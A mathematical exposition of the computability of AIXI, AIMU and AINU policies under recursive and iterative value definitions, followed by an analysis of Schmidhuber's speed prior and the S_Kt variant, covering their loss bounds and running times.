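Let δₜ be the loss from the choice in cycle t alone, which is what the agent would lose if it played perfectly from then on. If a is the action that the policy π chooses after h, then δₜ = V\*(h) − V\*(ha), where V\*(ha) is the best possible value after taking a. Subtracting the recursion for V^π, the value of π, from the one for V\* gives

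V\*(h) − V^π(h) = δₜ + (Γₜ₊₁ / Γₜ) · E[V\*(h′) − V^π(h′)],

where h′ is the history one cycle later. The same equation applies to h′, then to the history after it, and so on. If δₖ now stands for the largest loss the agent accepts in cycle k, the result is

V\*(h) − V^π(h) ≤ Σₖ (Γₖ / Γₜ) · δₖ, summed over all cycles k ≥ t.

With geometric discounting, Γₖ / Γₜ is γ^(k−t), so a loss of δ per choice can add up to δ / (1 − γ). For γ = 0.9, this is 10δ.

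The total loss can exceed ε. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, and that in every cycle "left" gives a reward of 0.99 and "right" gives 0.69. The next reward makes up a tenth of the value, so going right once lowers the value by 0.1 · 0.30 = 0.03, and the two actions are worth 0.99 and 0.96. Leike and Hutter's construction uses estimates within ε/2 = 0.05 of the true values, so it may estimate both actions at 0.95. An agent that breaks ties in favor of "right" then goes right forever, because it faces the same comparison in every cycle. Its value is 0.69 when 0.99 was possible. This loss of 0.30 is three times ε, although no single choice lowered the value by more than 0.03.

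The theorem is still true, because the agent can be stricter as time goes on. Let it accept a loss of at most ε · 2^(−k−1) in cycle k. None of the factors Γₖ / Γₜ exceeds 1, so the total loss from cycle t onwards is at most

Σₖ ε · 2^(−k−1) = ε · 2^(−t) ≤ ε/2, summed over all cycles k ≥ t.

The repaired policy stays at the same level of computability. After any given history, the tolerance is a fixed positive number computable from the cycle number, so the answers still eventually stop changing. Leike and Hutter remark that ε may shrink to zero over time at any computable rate. The repaired policy already has a shrinking tolerance, since its loss after cycle t is at most ε · 2^(−t).

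Halving the tolerance in every cycle is stricter than necessary. At cycle 100 the agent would have to distinguish values that differ by about 4 · 10^(−31) · ε. A tolerance of ε / (2k(k + 1)) in cycle k also adds up to ε/2 over all cycles, and at cycle 100 it is still ε/20,200.

For geometric discounting, a constant tolerance just below ε(1 − γ) is enough, but no constant tolerance works for the discount function γ(t) = 1/t². Under that function, the reward in cycle t makes up only about 1/t of the remaining value, so from about cycle 100 onwards no single reward is worth more than 0.01. An agent with a constant tolerance of 0.01 could turn down every reward from then on.

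### Planning in a known environment

AIMU, which is given its true environment as a computable measure μ, has an easier task. If the discount function is also computable, the agent can stop planning at the effective horizon h, because rewards after h cycles add at most Γₜ₊ₕ / Γₜ to the value. The remaining calculation is a finite combination of sums, products and maxima of computable numbers, so a program can compute V\* to any accuracy with a known error bound. It computes the value of each action to within half the tolerance and takes the action with the highest result. The program then halts and never has to revise its choice, so ε-optimal AIMU is computable.

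Optimal play is still only limit computable, again because of ties. A program that computes two values to more and more digits eventually detects any difference between them, but it never confirms that they are equal. With two actions, it can answer "left" until "right" proves better, so it changes its answer at most once. Ties are not a problem when the program can compute the values exactly, as in the earlier example with environments A and B.

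| Agent | Plans in | Best possible value | Optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMU | a known computable measure | Δ1 | Δ2 | Δ1 |
| AINU | a known semimeasure | Δ2 | Δ3 | Δ2 |
| AIXI | the universal mixture ξ | Δ2 | Δ3 | Δ2 |

The entries in the table are all upper bounds. AIXI can also cut off its plans at the effective horizon, but it remains uncomputable because the probabilities in the shortened plan still come from ξ. Once the agent accepts a small loss, the prior is the only remaining source of uncomputability.

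A near-optimal action can be computable and still take too long to compute. Suppose AIMU has 2 actions, 4 possible percepts, a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a permitted total loss of ε = 0.1. Losses can add up to ten times the loss per choice, so the agent may lose at most 0.01 per choice. Estimates can be too high for one action and too low for another, so each must be accurate to within 0.005. The agent must therefore plan 51 cycles ahead, the smallest h for which 0.9^h is below 0.005. Each cycle multiplies the number of possible histories by 2 · 4 = 8, and 8^51 is about 10^46. A computer that processed a billion histories per second would need about 4 · 10^29 years for one decision.

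The requirement of 51 cycles allows for errors in either direction. An agent needs fewer cycles if its only error comes from cutting off the plan. Let Vₕ be the best value obtainable from the next h cycles alone, and suppose that the agent computes it exactly, takes the first action of the best plan and then plans h cycles ahead again. After the first action, the old plan has h − 1 cycles left. The new plan covers one more cycle, and its value is at least as high because no reward is negative. Replanning therefore never lowers the expected value, so the losses do not accumulate and the agent achieves at least Vₕ, which is within 0.9^h of the optimum. For ε = 0.1, a plan of 22 cycles is enough. This involves 8^22, or about 7 · 10^19, histories, which would take the same computer more than 2,000 years.

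The number of histories grows this fast because the planner treats each one as a separate situation. If the latest observation contains everything relevant to the next decision, a planner can merge all histories that end in the same observation. Leike and Hutter cite a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that planning in such environments can be solved in polynomial time. An agent that plans in ξ cannot merge histories this way.

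## Lower bounds, and how the definition of value changes them

No program can find AIXI's actions, even by a method that doesn't approximate values. Upper bounds don't show this, but Leike and Hutter prove it for every universal machine, with a diagonal argument like the one against computable predictors.

### The environment adversarial to AIXI

Suppose a program could compute a policy π that is optimal in ξ. Another program could then run an environment μ that computes π's action in each cycle and compares it with the agent's. While the two match, every reward is 0. From the first cycle in which they differ, every reward is 1, whatever the agent does later. Since μ is computable, it belongs to the class that ξ mixes and has a fixed weight w(μ) > 0.

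Now let π itself act in μ. The contradiction takes four steps:

1. The agent never deviates from π, so all its rewards are 0.
2. The probability ξ(h) of this history can only fall as the history gets longer, but by dominance it never falls below w(μ). It therefore converges to some c > 0. After the history h, the probability under ξ that π will receive zeros forever is c / ξ(h), which approaches 1. The value of π in ξ is at most 1 − c / ξ(h), so it approaches 0.
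3. The agent could deviate at any time. The posterior weight of μ is w(μ) / ξ(h), because μ gave the history probability 1, and this is at least w(μ). In μ, deviating earns a reward of 1 in every remaining cycle. The value of deviating in ξ is therefore at least w(μ).
4. At some point the value of π falls below w(μ). Deviating is then better than following π, so π is not optimal.

For example, suppose w(μ) = 0.001, c = 0.4, and ξ(h) has fallen to 0.4002. The value of following π is then at most 0.0005, while the value of deviating is at least 0.0025.

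For the second step, Leike and Hutter cite a theorem by Hutter that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy. The proof requires μ only to belong to AIXI's class of environments. Applying the same recipe to AIXI's true policy must therefore produce an environment outside the class, where AIXI would receive no reward and none of its guarantees apply.

Part of the argument also applies to near-optimal policies. If π is computable but not optimal, its value in ξ still approaches 0 when it interacts with μ, while the best possible value stays at or above w(μ), so its loss can't shrink to zero. The repaired policy from the previous section is therefore uncomputable on every universal machine, because its loss after cycle t is at most ε · 2^(−t). For a fixed ε, the argument doesn't rule out a computable policy with loss at most ε if w(μ) is smaller than ε, which it may well be if π needs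 a long program.

### Near-optimal actions that solve the halting problem

To get a lower bound for a fixed ε, Leike and Hutter choose the universal mixture themselves. They show that the resulting agent is Σ1-hard, meaning a program can translate every Σ1 question into a question about the agent's actions. Anyone who could look up those actions could therefore solve the halting problem.

The construction starts with an environment ν that copies ξ until the first observation of 0. If that 0 comes after n ones, the next action has lasting consequences:

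- "Left" leads to a reward of ½ in every later cycle.
- "Right" leads to a reward of 1 in every later cycle if program number n halts. If it doesn't halt, the environment ends, with no further percepts or rewards.

A program can approximate ν from below without ever detecting that program n runs forever, by leaving the probability of the rewards after "right" at zero until program n halts.

The new mixture ξ′ = ½ν + ⅛ξ is universal because it contains ξ with a fixed positive weight. During the warm-up, ν and ξ assign the same probabilities to everything, so their weights stay in the ratio 4 to 1. When the agent has to choose, ν has a weight of 0.8 and ξ has a weight of 0.2. If program n halts, "right" is better by ½ in ν, which adds 0.4 to its lead in the mixture. ξ can reduce that lead by at most 0.2, so "right" stays ahead by at least 0.2. If program n does not halt, the same calculation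 puts "left" ahead by at least 0.2. Leike and Hutter use the weights ½ and ⅛ without dividing by their sum, which gives a gap of at least 1/8. They choose a smaller ε, 1/9, so every ε-optimal policy for ξ′ goes right exactly when program n halts.

So no program can compute an ε-optimal policy for ξ′, but a program can approximate one in the limit by starting with "left" and changing to "right" if program n halts.

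The bound depends heavily on the choice of machine. Because ν copies ξ, warm-up cannot raise its posterior weight above its prior share. On a machine where this share is 2^(−100), the halting question changes the value of an action by at most 2^(−100), and an agent with ε = 1/9 can ignore it. Leike and Hutter note that their first theorem holds for every machine but concerns only optimal policies, while their second covers ε-optimal policies but only on one particular machine.

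### Exact optimality in a known environment

Leike and Hutter prove Π2-hardness for AINU, which plans in a known semimeasure. They use an infinite family of environments ρ₀, ρ₁, ρ₂, … In each, observations are fair coin flips and rewards are 0 until the first observation of 0. If that 0 comes after n ones, the action "Left" then leads to a reward of 1 forever in every ρᵢ. The action "Right" leads to the same rewards in ρᵢ if program n halts on input i, and otherwise the environment ends.

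AINU plans in the mixture ν that gives ρᵢ the weight 2^(−i−1). "Left" is worth 1. "Right" is worth 1 minus the total weight of the ρᵢ for which program n fails to halt on input i. If program n fails to halt only on input 2, for example, "right" is worth 7/8. The two actions tie exactly when program n halts on every input, so an agent that breaks ties in favour of "right" goes right exactly when this Π2 condition holds.

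Always going left is also optimal, as in the earlier example of a tie, so the hardness comes entirely from the tie-breaking rule. The theorem therefore leaves open whether some environment makes every optimal policy this hard to find.

The opponent from the previous section provides such an environment, although neither version of Leike and Hutter's paper contains the argument. When a program guesses which of two actions is better, this opponent raises the value of the other. Let the number n of ones select the n-th program as a candidate for approximating an optimal policy. The opponent plays against that program's guesses and produces estimates, which become the probabilities that "left" and "right" lead to a reward of 1 forever. If the guesses settle, they settle on the worse action, and if they never settle, the program does not approximate any policy. Every limit-computable policy has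 some program that approximates it, so none of these policies is optimal in this environment, however they break ties.

### Two definitions of value

When a semimeasure loses probability, the environment may stop producing percepts, as it does after "right" in the examples above. The value of a policy then depends on what happens to the rewards that the agent received before the end. The report has so far used the recursive value V, which counts them all. In his 2005 book, Hutter defined AIXI with the iterative value W, which counts rewards only in histories that go on forever. Leaving out the actions, which both definitions treat as inputs, the formulas are

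V(h) = (1/Γₜ) · Σₖ Σ γ(k) · rₖ · ν(eₜ…eₖ | h), summed over all cycles k ≥ t and all percepts up to k,

W(h) = (1/Γₜ) · lim Σ ν(eₜ…eₘ | h) · [γ(t) · rₜ + … + γ(m) · rₘ] as m → ∞, summed over all percepts up to m.

In V, the weight of a reward includes the probability that the environment lasts until that reward. In W, it includes the probability that the environment lasts until cycle m, in the limit as m goes to infinity. The two values are equal if the environment is a measure, so the choice doesn't affect AIMU, but it does affect AIXI because ξ is only a semimeasure. Leike and Hutter explain the iterative version as the natural adaptation of minimax search, the standard method for games such as chess.

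The main example has one decision. "Left" gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. "Right" gives a small reward, say 0.01, followed by zeros forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first reward carries a tenth of the total weight, so the recursive values are 0.1 for "left" and 0.001 for "right". The iterative value of "left" is 0, because no history that begins this way goes on forever. An agent that maximises iterative value therefore goes right and collects a hundredth of the reward available. Reducing the small reward further brings the loss as close to total as desired.

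Suppose that in each cycle a reward of 1 arrives with probability 0.99, and otherwise the environment ends. The recursive value is about 0.91, but the iterative value is 0 because the probability of surviving m cycles is 0.99^m, which tends to zero as m grows. If every action carries the same risk, every policy has an iterative value of 0, so the iterative value can't be used to rank them.

Leike and Hutter decline to discuss whether an environment can end. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare two interpretations of the lost probability. It may be a chance of death, after which no more rewards arrive, or it may represent ignorance, because a hypothesis that has stopped making predictions is compatible with any continuation. For the second interpretation, they use the Choquet integral, a form of expected value for incomplete probabilities,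 which assumes the worst continuation. If the smallest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is zero reward forever, and both interpretations lead to the recursive value.

When 0 is not a possible reward, the interpretations can lead to opposite choices. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1 in every cycle. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the environment has a ½ probability of ending before the reward arrives. The discount weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Always taking action 1 has a value of 1. If ending means death, always taking action 2 has a value of 2/3. If ending means ignorance of what follows, the worst case is a reward of 1 in every cycle from then on, which raises the value of always taking action 2 to 4/3.

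The zero point of the reward scale also matters when environments can end. Leike and Hutter note that adding a constant to every reward leaves optimal policies unchanged if the environment is a measure. If it is a semimeasure, the constant can change them, because the agent receives it only while the environment lasts. For example, subtracting 1 from every reward so that rewards lie between −1 and 0 makes ending the best possible outcome. Wyeth and Hutter cite 2016 work by Martin, Everitt and Hutter on the suicidal behaviour of agents with negative rewards.

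### Why the iterative value is harder to compute

When a program approximates the recursive value, planning further ahead never lowers its estimate of the numerator. For the iterative value, a longer plan adds rewards but also lowers the probability of surviving to its end. In the example with a survival probability of 0.99, the values for plans of 10, 30, 100 and 500 cycles are about 0.59, 0.71, 0.37 and 0.007. For a semimeasure, a program can approximate even these intermediate values only from below. It therefore has to approximate one limit inside another, and its early estimates may be too high or too low.

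Leike and Hutter show that the best possible iterative value W\* is Π2-computable and therefore in Δ3, one level above the recursive value. Their general theorems then put optimal policies in Δ4 and ε-optimal policies in Δ3. If the agent has a fixed finite lifetime, the outer limit disappears and the levels are the same as for the recursive value.

The extra level is necessary for some mixtures. Leike and Hutter modify the environment based on the halting question so that, after "right", the first reward arrives if program n halts on input 0, the second if it also halts on input 1, and so on. The environment ends at the first input on which the program doesn't halt. "Left" still gives a reward of ½ forever.

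Suppose program n halts on the first 20 inputs but not on the 21st. With a discount factor of 0.9, the recursive value of "right" is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 0.88. Its iterative value is 0, however late the first failure comes, and would be 1 if the program halted on every input. A mixture with the same weights as ξ′ then makes every ε-optimal policy decide whether the program halts on every input, which is a Π2 question, again with ε = 1/9. The gap between the actions' values is too large for exact ties to matter.

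With this mixture, even a near-optimal iterative AIXI would have to answer all Π2 questions, which no limit-computable policy can do. It therefore fails to be limit-computable, which is Leike and Hutter's minimum standard for an ideal agent. They compare the difference between the two values to the difference between M and the measure mixture, which, like the iterative value, excludes everything that ends.

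The table lists their bounds for infinite horizons. Each entry gives an upper bound, then a hardness result that holds for one specially built environment or universal machine.

| Agent | Optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| AINU, recursive value | Δ3, Π2-hard | Δ2, Σ1-hard |
| AIXI, recursive value | Δ3, Σ1-hard | Δ2, Σ1-hard |
| AINU, iterative value | Δ4, Σ3-hard | Δ3, Π2-hard |
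| AIXI, iterative value | Δ4, Π2-hard | Δ3, Π2-hard |

The Σ3-hardness of iterative AINU depends on a tie-breaking rule, as does the Π2-hardness of recursive AINU. In that construction, "left" is worth 0 and "right" is never worth less, so a policy that always goes right is optimal.

### Is AIXI limit computable?

The proofs in this work establish different results depending on how value is defined. Many readers know the work for the statement, in the abstract of both versions, that AIXI is not limit computable.

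In 2015, Leike and Hutter used the iterative value as the standard definition and introduced the recursive value near the end, as a remedy. They gave two reasons why AIXI is not limit computable: exact ties between actions, and the condition that the agent survives forever. Their theorem on ε-optimal iterative AIXI with an infinite horizon proves this for at least one universal machine, since an optimal policy is also ε-optimal.

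The journal version made the recursive value the standard definition and swapped the symbols V and W. The new definition removed the need to treat finite lifetimes separately. Leike and Hutter also corrected a flaw that Manlio Valenti had found in the proof about the iterative value. Their March 2018 abstract still claims that AIXI is not limit computable, but the results for recursive AIXI don't support this. Those results are an upper bound of Δ3, a proof that AIXI is uncomputable on every machine, and Σ1-hardness on one machine. All three are compatible with a limit-computable AIXI, because the halting problem is both Σ1-hard and limit computable. The Π2-hardness of AINU doesn't support the claim either, since it concerns an environment that is not a universal mixture.

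Later work by one of the same authors is more cautious. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write only that AIXI "may be as hard as" Δ3 without an allowance of ε.

Extending the opponent argument proves the claim for recursive AIXI on a specially built mixture. This extension is also missing from the published papers. Assume two actions and a computable discount function. Let ν copy ξ until the first 0, and combine ν and ξ in the ratio 4 to 1 as before. If the 0 comes after n ones, the opponent plays against the n-th program. The opponent controls the probabilities that "left" and "right" lead to a reward of 1 forever in ν, but it can only raise them.

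Here ξ also contributes to the values of both actions, and the opponent cannot control ξ, but it can compensate. All amounts below are shares of the current estimate of the history's probability, so the comparison is between numerators, whose estimates never fall. The contribution of ξ is at most 0.2 for each action. Whenever it rises for the action that the program currently guesses, the opponent raises the value of the other action just enough to preserve that action's lead. These corrections add up to at most 0.4. The leads start at 0.05 and halve at every switch, so they add less than 0.1. The opponent therefore needs less than 0.5 in total and has 0.8 available. As before, if the program's guesses settle, they settle on the worse action, so no optimal policy for this mixture is limit computable, however it breaks ties.

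AIXI may be limit computable on other machines. Ties between actions are the only obstacle to finding the best action in the limit, so a machine whose universal mixture never produced a tie would be enough. AIXI would also be limit computable if there were only finitely many ties, because a program could store the correct actions for those histories in a table.

Leike and Hutter end the journal version with three open questions. They ask whether some universal mixture makes iterative AIXI face infinitely many ties, which would raise the lower bound, and whether another limits it to finitely many, which would reduce the upper bound. They also ask whether the lower bounds for the measure mixture and its normalised version hold on every universal machine. Neither of the 2025 papers answers any of these questions. *Value Under Ignorance* proves that the best possible value at the start of a history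 can be approximated from below if rewards are nonnegative and include 0. But Wyeth and Hutter note that this does not directly improve the result for ε-optimal AIXI, which needs only limit-computable values.

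## Speed priors: definition, prediction and running time

In M, a program's weight does not depend on how long the program takes to print x. If the weight fell with running time, an algorithm could ignore programs that had run for long enough, and the prior would be computable. Jürgen Schmidhuber defined such a prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) and presented it again in *The Speed Prior* (2002). Filan, Hutter and Leike introduced a variant in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) and worked out what each version can predict and how long it takes to compute.

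### The FAST algorithm

Schmidhuber's prior comes from an algorithm called FAST, which he adapted from a search method by Leonid Levin. FAST works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps, then starts again from the beginning in phase i + 1. The table shows how many steps each program gets.

| Phase | 1-bit programs | 2-bit programs | 3-bit programs | Total steps in the phase |
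|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 24 |

In phase i, each program of length ℓ gets 2^(i−ℓ) steps. There are 2^ℓ programs of that length, so together they use 2^i steps. The phase covers i lengths and therefore takes i · 2^i steps in total.

Let t(p, x) be the number of steps that p needs to print x. Then p prints x in phase i exactly when t(p, x) ≤ 2^(i−|p|), which is the same as

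|p| + log₂ t(p, x) ≤ i.

The minimum of the left side over all programs p that print x is Kt(x), the Levin complexity of x. Adding one bit to the program increases the left side as much as doubling the running time does. Schmidhuber points out that FAST prints every computable sequence as quickly as the fastest program for it, up to a constant factor that depends on the program, even though it also runs all other programs.

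### Two priors

Schmidhuber's speed prior gives phase i the weight 2^(−i):

S_Fast(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−i) · Σ 2^(−|p|), where the inner sum runs over the programs that print x in phase i.

The speed prior of a string x is the probability that a random procedure, which Schmidhuber calls GUESS, prints a string beginning with x. GUESS tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this takes i tosses, the limit on running time is 2^i steps. GUESS then runs the universal machine, tossing the coin to choose each program bit the machine requests and halving the limit each time.

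A short calculation removes the phases from the formula. Let i₀ be the first phase in which p prints x. The program prints x in every later phase too, so its total contribution is

2^(−|p|) · (2^(−i₀) + 2^(−i₀−1) + …) = 2 · 2^(−i₀) · 2^(−|p|).

Since i₀ is the Kt-cost rounded up, 2^(−i₀) lies between half of 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x) and the whole of it. Up to a factor of at most 2, therefore,

S_Fast(x) ≈ Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x), summed over all programs that print x.

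The length of the program counts twice. A longer program first succeeds in a later phase, and it also has a lower weight within each phase. Filan and colleagues define their variant so that the length counts only once:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x).

Counting the programs that print x in each phase, without weighting them by length, gives S_Kt, again up to a constant factor.

Suppose only two programs print some string x. One is 10 bits long and runs for 2^20 steps, about a million. The other is 20 bits long and runs for 32 steps.

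| | Short, slow program | Long, fast program |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 bits | 20 bits |
| Steps to print x | 2^20 | 2^5 |
| First successful phase | 30 | 25 |
| Contribution to M | 2^(−10) | 2^(−20) |
| Contribution to S_Kt | 2^(−30) | 2^(−25) |
| Contribution to S_Fast, by the simplified formula | 2^(−40) | 2^(−45) |

M favours the short program by a factor of 1,024, and S_Kt favours the fast one by a factor of 32. S_Fast also favours the short program, because the fast program's ten extra bits reduce its weight by a factor of 2^20, while its speed increases it by a factor of only 2^15.

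Speed matters more as strings get longer. Suppose both programs print the same endless sequence, and the short one needs 20n³ steps for the first n symbols while the long one needs 20n. The long program's advantage then grows as n². It overtakes the short one at n = 32 under S_Kt and at n = 1,024 under S_Fast, but never under M.

### Why penalise slow programs?

Schmidhuber objects that M ignores the resources that computation requires. No computable function of x gives a phase of FAST by which every program that contributes to M(x) has printed x. He therefore compares M to a version of FAST that picks its phase at random but gives zero probability to every phase with a computable number. He replaces M with the postulate that the total probability of everything the most efficient method cannot compute within time t should be inversely proportional to t.

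Schmidhuber supports the postulate with an argument about the universe. If a programmer with large but limited resources is running all computable universes by the most efficient method, FAST, an observer in one of them should consider it unlikely that the programmer will ever reach a very late phase. He therefore predicts that events that look random, such as neutron decay, follow a short and fast pseudorandom algorithm that nobody has found yet. He also puts the probability that the universe will last 2^n times longer than it has so far at no more than 2^(−n), unless its early states were unusually hard to compute, and he concedes that nobody can verify this. The argument relies on an account of the world's origin that has no independent evidence. For a theory of prediction, the stronger reason to adopt the postulate is practical, because penalizing time makes the prior computable.

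Filan and colleagues name two properties that justify calling a distribution a speed prior, and they know of no distributions besides S_Fast and S_Kt that have both. One is Schmidhuber's postulate. Under S_Kt, the total probability of all strings that no program can print within t steps is at most 1/t, so strings that take more than a million steps have a total probability of at most one in a million. To avoid double counting, the sum includes only the shortest such strings, those whose shorter initial parts can all be printed within t steps. Every program p for one of these strings needs more than t steps, so it contributes less than 2^(−|p|) / t, where |p| is the program's length. None of these programs is the beginning of another, so the weights 2^(−|p|) are the probabilities of mutually exclusive coin-flip sequences and add up to at most 1, which gives the 1/t bound.

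A program needs at least n steps to print n symbols, so the same argument shows that the total probability of all strings of length n under S_Kt is at most 1/n. This total tends to zero as n grows, while under M it stays above a positive constant, the probability that the universal machine prints forever. Schmidhuber accepts that infinite futures therefore have probability zero. Prediction is still possible because it depends only on the relative sizes of S_Kt(x0) and S_Kt(x1).

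The other property is that slow explanations become irrelevant as data accumulate. Suppose a program p prints the first n symbols of a sequence within f(n) steps, and let g(n) grow faster than f(n). Programs that need at least g(n) steps together contribute at most 1/g(n) to S_Kt, while p alone contributes at least 2^(−|p|) / f(n). The ratio of the slow programs' contribution to p's is therefore at most 2^|p| · f(n) / g(n), which tends to zero. For the 20-bit program above, with f(n) = 20n and g(n) = 20n³, this bound falls below 1% once n exceeds 10,240. For a 100-bit program, n must exceed about 10^16, so the property is of little use for short sequences.

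### What S_Kt can predict

The main theorem by Filan and colleagues concerns measures that are estimable in polynomial time. A measure μ has this property if a program can compute a fraction within a constant factor of μ(x) in time polynomial in the length of x. The theorem also requires these fractions to form a semimeasure.

At each step the predictor chooses the prediction with the lowest expected loss according to its prior, and then sees the next symbol and suffers a loss between 0 and 1. Let L be the expected total loss, over n steps, of an informed predictor that knows μ. The predictor based on S_Kt then has an expected total loss of at most

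L + 2D + 2√(L · D), where D = E[ln(μ(x) / S_Kt(x))] = O(log n).

Here x is the string of the first n symbols. The inequality holds for any prior and comes from Hutter's 2005 book. The new result is that D grows only logarithmically for S_Kt.

The proof builds a decoder that turns coin flips into samples from ν, the estimate of μ. The decoder reads its input as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. It assigns each string x an interval of length ν(x) and prints x as soon as the digits it has read place the number inside that interval. Suppose ν gives a first symbol of 0 the probability ¾. The interval for 0 then runs from 0 to 0.75, and the interval for 1 runs from 0.75 to 1. If the first input bit is 0, the number is below 0.5, so the decoder can print a 0 at once. If the first bit is 1, the number could be in either interval, so the decoder has to read another bit.

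Any interval contains a block of numbers that share their first few binary digits and that fills at least a quarter of the interval. The string x therefore has an input of at most log₂(1/ν(x)) + 2 bits. The decoder needs only polynomial time to compute its intervals, and a universal machine can simulate it with a fixed number of extra bits and a polynomial slowdown. This single program already gives

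S_Kt(x) ≥ c · μ(x) / q,

where c is a constant and q is a polynomial in n and log(1/μ(x)). The expected value of log₂(1/μ(x)) is the entropy of the first n symbols, which is at most n bits. The expected logarithm of q is therefore O(log n), and so is D.

For example, suppose the simulated decoder adds 100 bits and takes n³ steps. For a million symbols, D is then at most 100 ln 2 + ln 4 + 3 ln 10^6, or about 112. If the informed predictor mispredicts 10% of the symbols, so L = 100,000, the S_Kt predictor makes at most about 6,900 more errors than the informed predictor, or 0.7% of all predictions. If the sequence is deterministic and the informed predictor makes no errors, the bound is 2D, or about 224 errors.

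For the same deterministic sequence, the bound for M stays at about 139 errors however long the sequence gets, while the bound for S_Kt rises by about 14 each time the sequence becomes ten times longer. Replacing M with the computable prior S_Kt therefore turns a finite bound on total error into one that grows logarithmically. It also removes any guarantee for sources whose probabilities are computable but take more than polynomial time to estimate.

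### Where the doubled length breaks the proof

The same decoder proves much less for S_Fast. Its program for x has about log₂(1/μ(x)) bits, and counting the length twice squares the probability:

S_Fast(x) ≥ c · μ(x)² / q.

A sequence of 1,000 fair coin flips has true probability 2^(−1000). S_Kt assigns it at least this much, up to a constant and the polynomial factor, but the corresponding program contributes only about 2^(−2000) to S_Fast. In general, the bound on D for S_Fast becomes O(log n) plus the entropy of the first n symbols. For coin flips this entropy is n ln 2 nats, so the theorem would allow a loss proportional to n. Any predictor meets such a bound because the loss per step never exceeds 1.

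Filan and colleagues use the uniform measure to illustrate why a bound with an exponentially growing factor does not guarantee learning. The uniform measure gives every string x of length n the probability 2^(−n), which is at least 2^(−n) · μ(x) for every measure μ. Yet it always gives each possible next symbol probability ½, so it learns nothing. M falls below μ by at most a constant factor and S_Kt by at most a polynomial factor, and both factors are small enough for learning.

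Sharper estimates cannot save this proof for S_Fast. Filan and colleagues do not show this, but it takes only a few lines. Running times are at least 1, and a sum of squares of positive numbers is at most the square of their sum, so

S_Fast(x) ≤ 2 · Σ 2^(−2|p|) ≤ 2 · (Σ 2^(−|p|))² = 2 · M(x)².

It follows that ln(μ(x) / S_Fast(x)) is at least ln(1/μ(x)) + 2 ln(μ(x)/M(x)) − ln 2. The expected value of ln(μ(x)/M(x)) is never negative, so D is at least the entropy of the first n symbols minus ln 2. If that entropy grows in proportion to n, so does D.

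D also counts the probability that S_Fast loses as strings get longer, so a large D does not prove that S_Fast predicts badly. If S_Fast squared every conditional probability, each side of a fair coin would get ¼, and the comparison between the two sides would still be correct. But if it rains on 30% of days, squaring gives 0.09 for rain and 0.49 for dry weather, which become 0.16 and 0.84 after rescaling. Suppose the loss is 0.25 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 1 for getting wet. Under the true probabilities, the expected loss is 0.175 with the umbrella and 0.3 without it. Under the distorted ones, leaving the umbrella at home appears better, and the predictor loses an extra 0.125 per day on average. Whether S_Fast behaves like this is an open question. Filan and colleagues suspect that their result for stochastic sequences does not hold for S_Fast.

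For deterministic sequences, the doubling does little harm. If one program p prints the whole sequence, |p| stays the same as n grows, so counting it twice lowers the probability by a fixed factor. When p runs in polynomial time, the number of errors is at most −2 ln S_Fast(x), which is no more than 4|p| ln 2 + 2 ln t(p, x) and is again O(log n). For a 100-bit program that takes n³ steps, the bound for a million symbols is about 360 errors instead of 224. This bound covers the kind of world Schmidhuber believes in, where a short and fast program produces even the apparent noise. Before 2016, the only known loss bounds for S_Fast assumed that a prior like S_Fast had generated the data.

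### How long the priors take to compute

The doubled length makes S_Fast much faster to compute than S_Kt. The table gives the time needed to approximate each prior to within a fixed relative error ε, where n is the length of the string.

| | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Any string | exponential, 2^(O(n)) | doubly exponential, 2^(2^(O(n))) |
| Strings along a sequence computable in polynomial time | polynomial | 2 to the power of a polynomial in n |
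| Polynomial time for all strings | impossible | impossible |

To approximate S_Fast(x), an algorithm runs FAST for k phases and adds up the contributions. All later phases together can add at most 2^(−k), so the algorithm can stop once 2^(−k) is at most ε times the sum so far. M does not allow this kind of test. The running time is at most exponential in the length n of x, because a program of about n bits can contain x and copy it to the output. This makes S_Fast(x) at least 2^(−2n) divided by a polynomial, so about 2n phases are enough. For a string of 100 symbols, that means about 2^200 steps, or 10^60.

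For S_Kt the later phases matter more. After k phases, every program p the algorithm has missed has a Kt-cost above k. Since p needs at least |p| steps to read its own bits, it takes more than k/2 steps. The missing contributions therefore add up to less than 2/k, which shrinks far more slowly than 2^(−k). (Filan and colleagues divide the missing programs into those with more than k bits and those that take more than 2^k steps. This division leaves out a program with 0.6k bits and 2^(0.6k) steps, but the argument here covers it, and their conclusion stands.) S_Kt(x) may be as small as 2^(−n) divided by a polynomial, so k must be of order 2^n, and the number of steps is exponential in k. With n = 10 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring polynomial factors, S_Fast takes 24 phases and S_Kt takes 20,480.

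No polynomial-time algorithm can approximate S_Fast or S_Kt on all strings to within a relative error ε < 1. The proof adapts the diagonal argument against M to polynomial time. If such an algorithm existed for either prior S, a program could use it to build a sequence by always choosing the symbol with the lower approximate probability. If ε = 0.1, each step multiplies S by at most 0.55, so S is at most 0.55^n after n steps. But the program runs in polynomial time, so S must be at least a constant divided by a polynomial in n. If the program has 200 bits and takes n^5 steps, the two bounds for S_Kt contradict each other from about n = 280 onwards.

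Filan and colleagues derive the contradiction for S_Kt from their loss bounds, which limit the predictor to O(log n) errors when it would make n. For S_Fast, they add up errors in the conditional probabilities, and the last step of their proof works only for ε below ½. The proof above works for both priors and, with 0.55 replaced by (1 + ε)/2, for every ε below 1.

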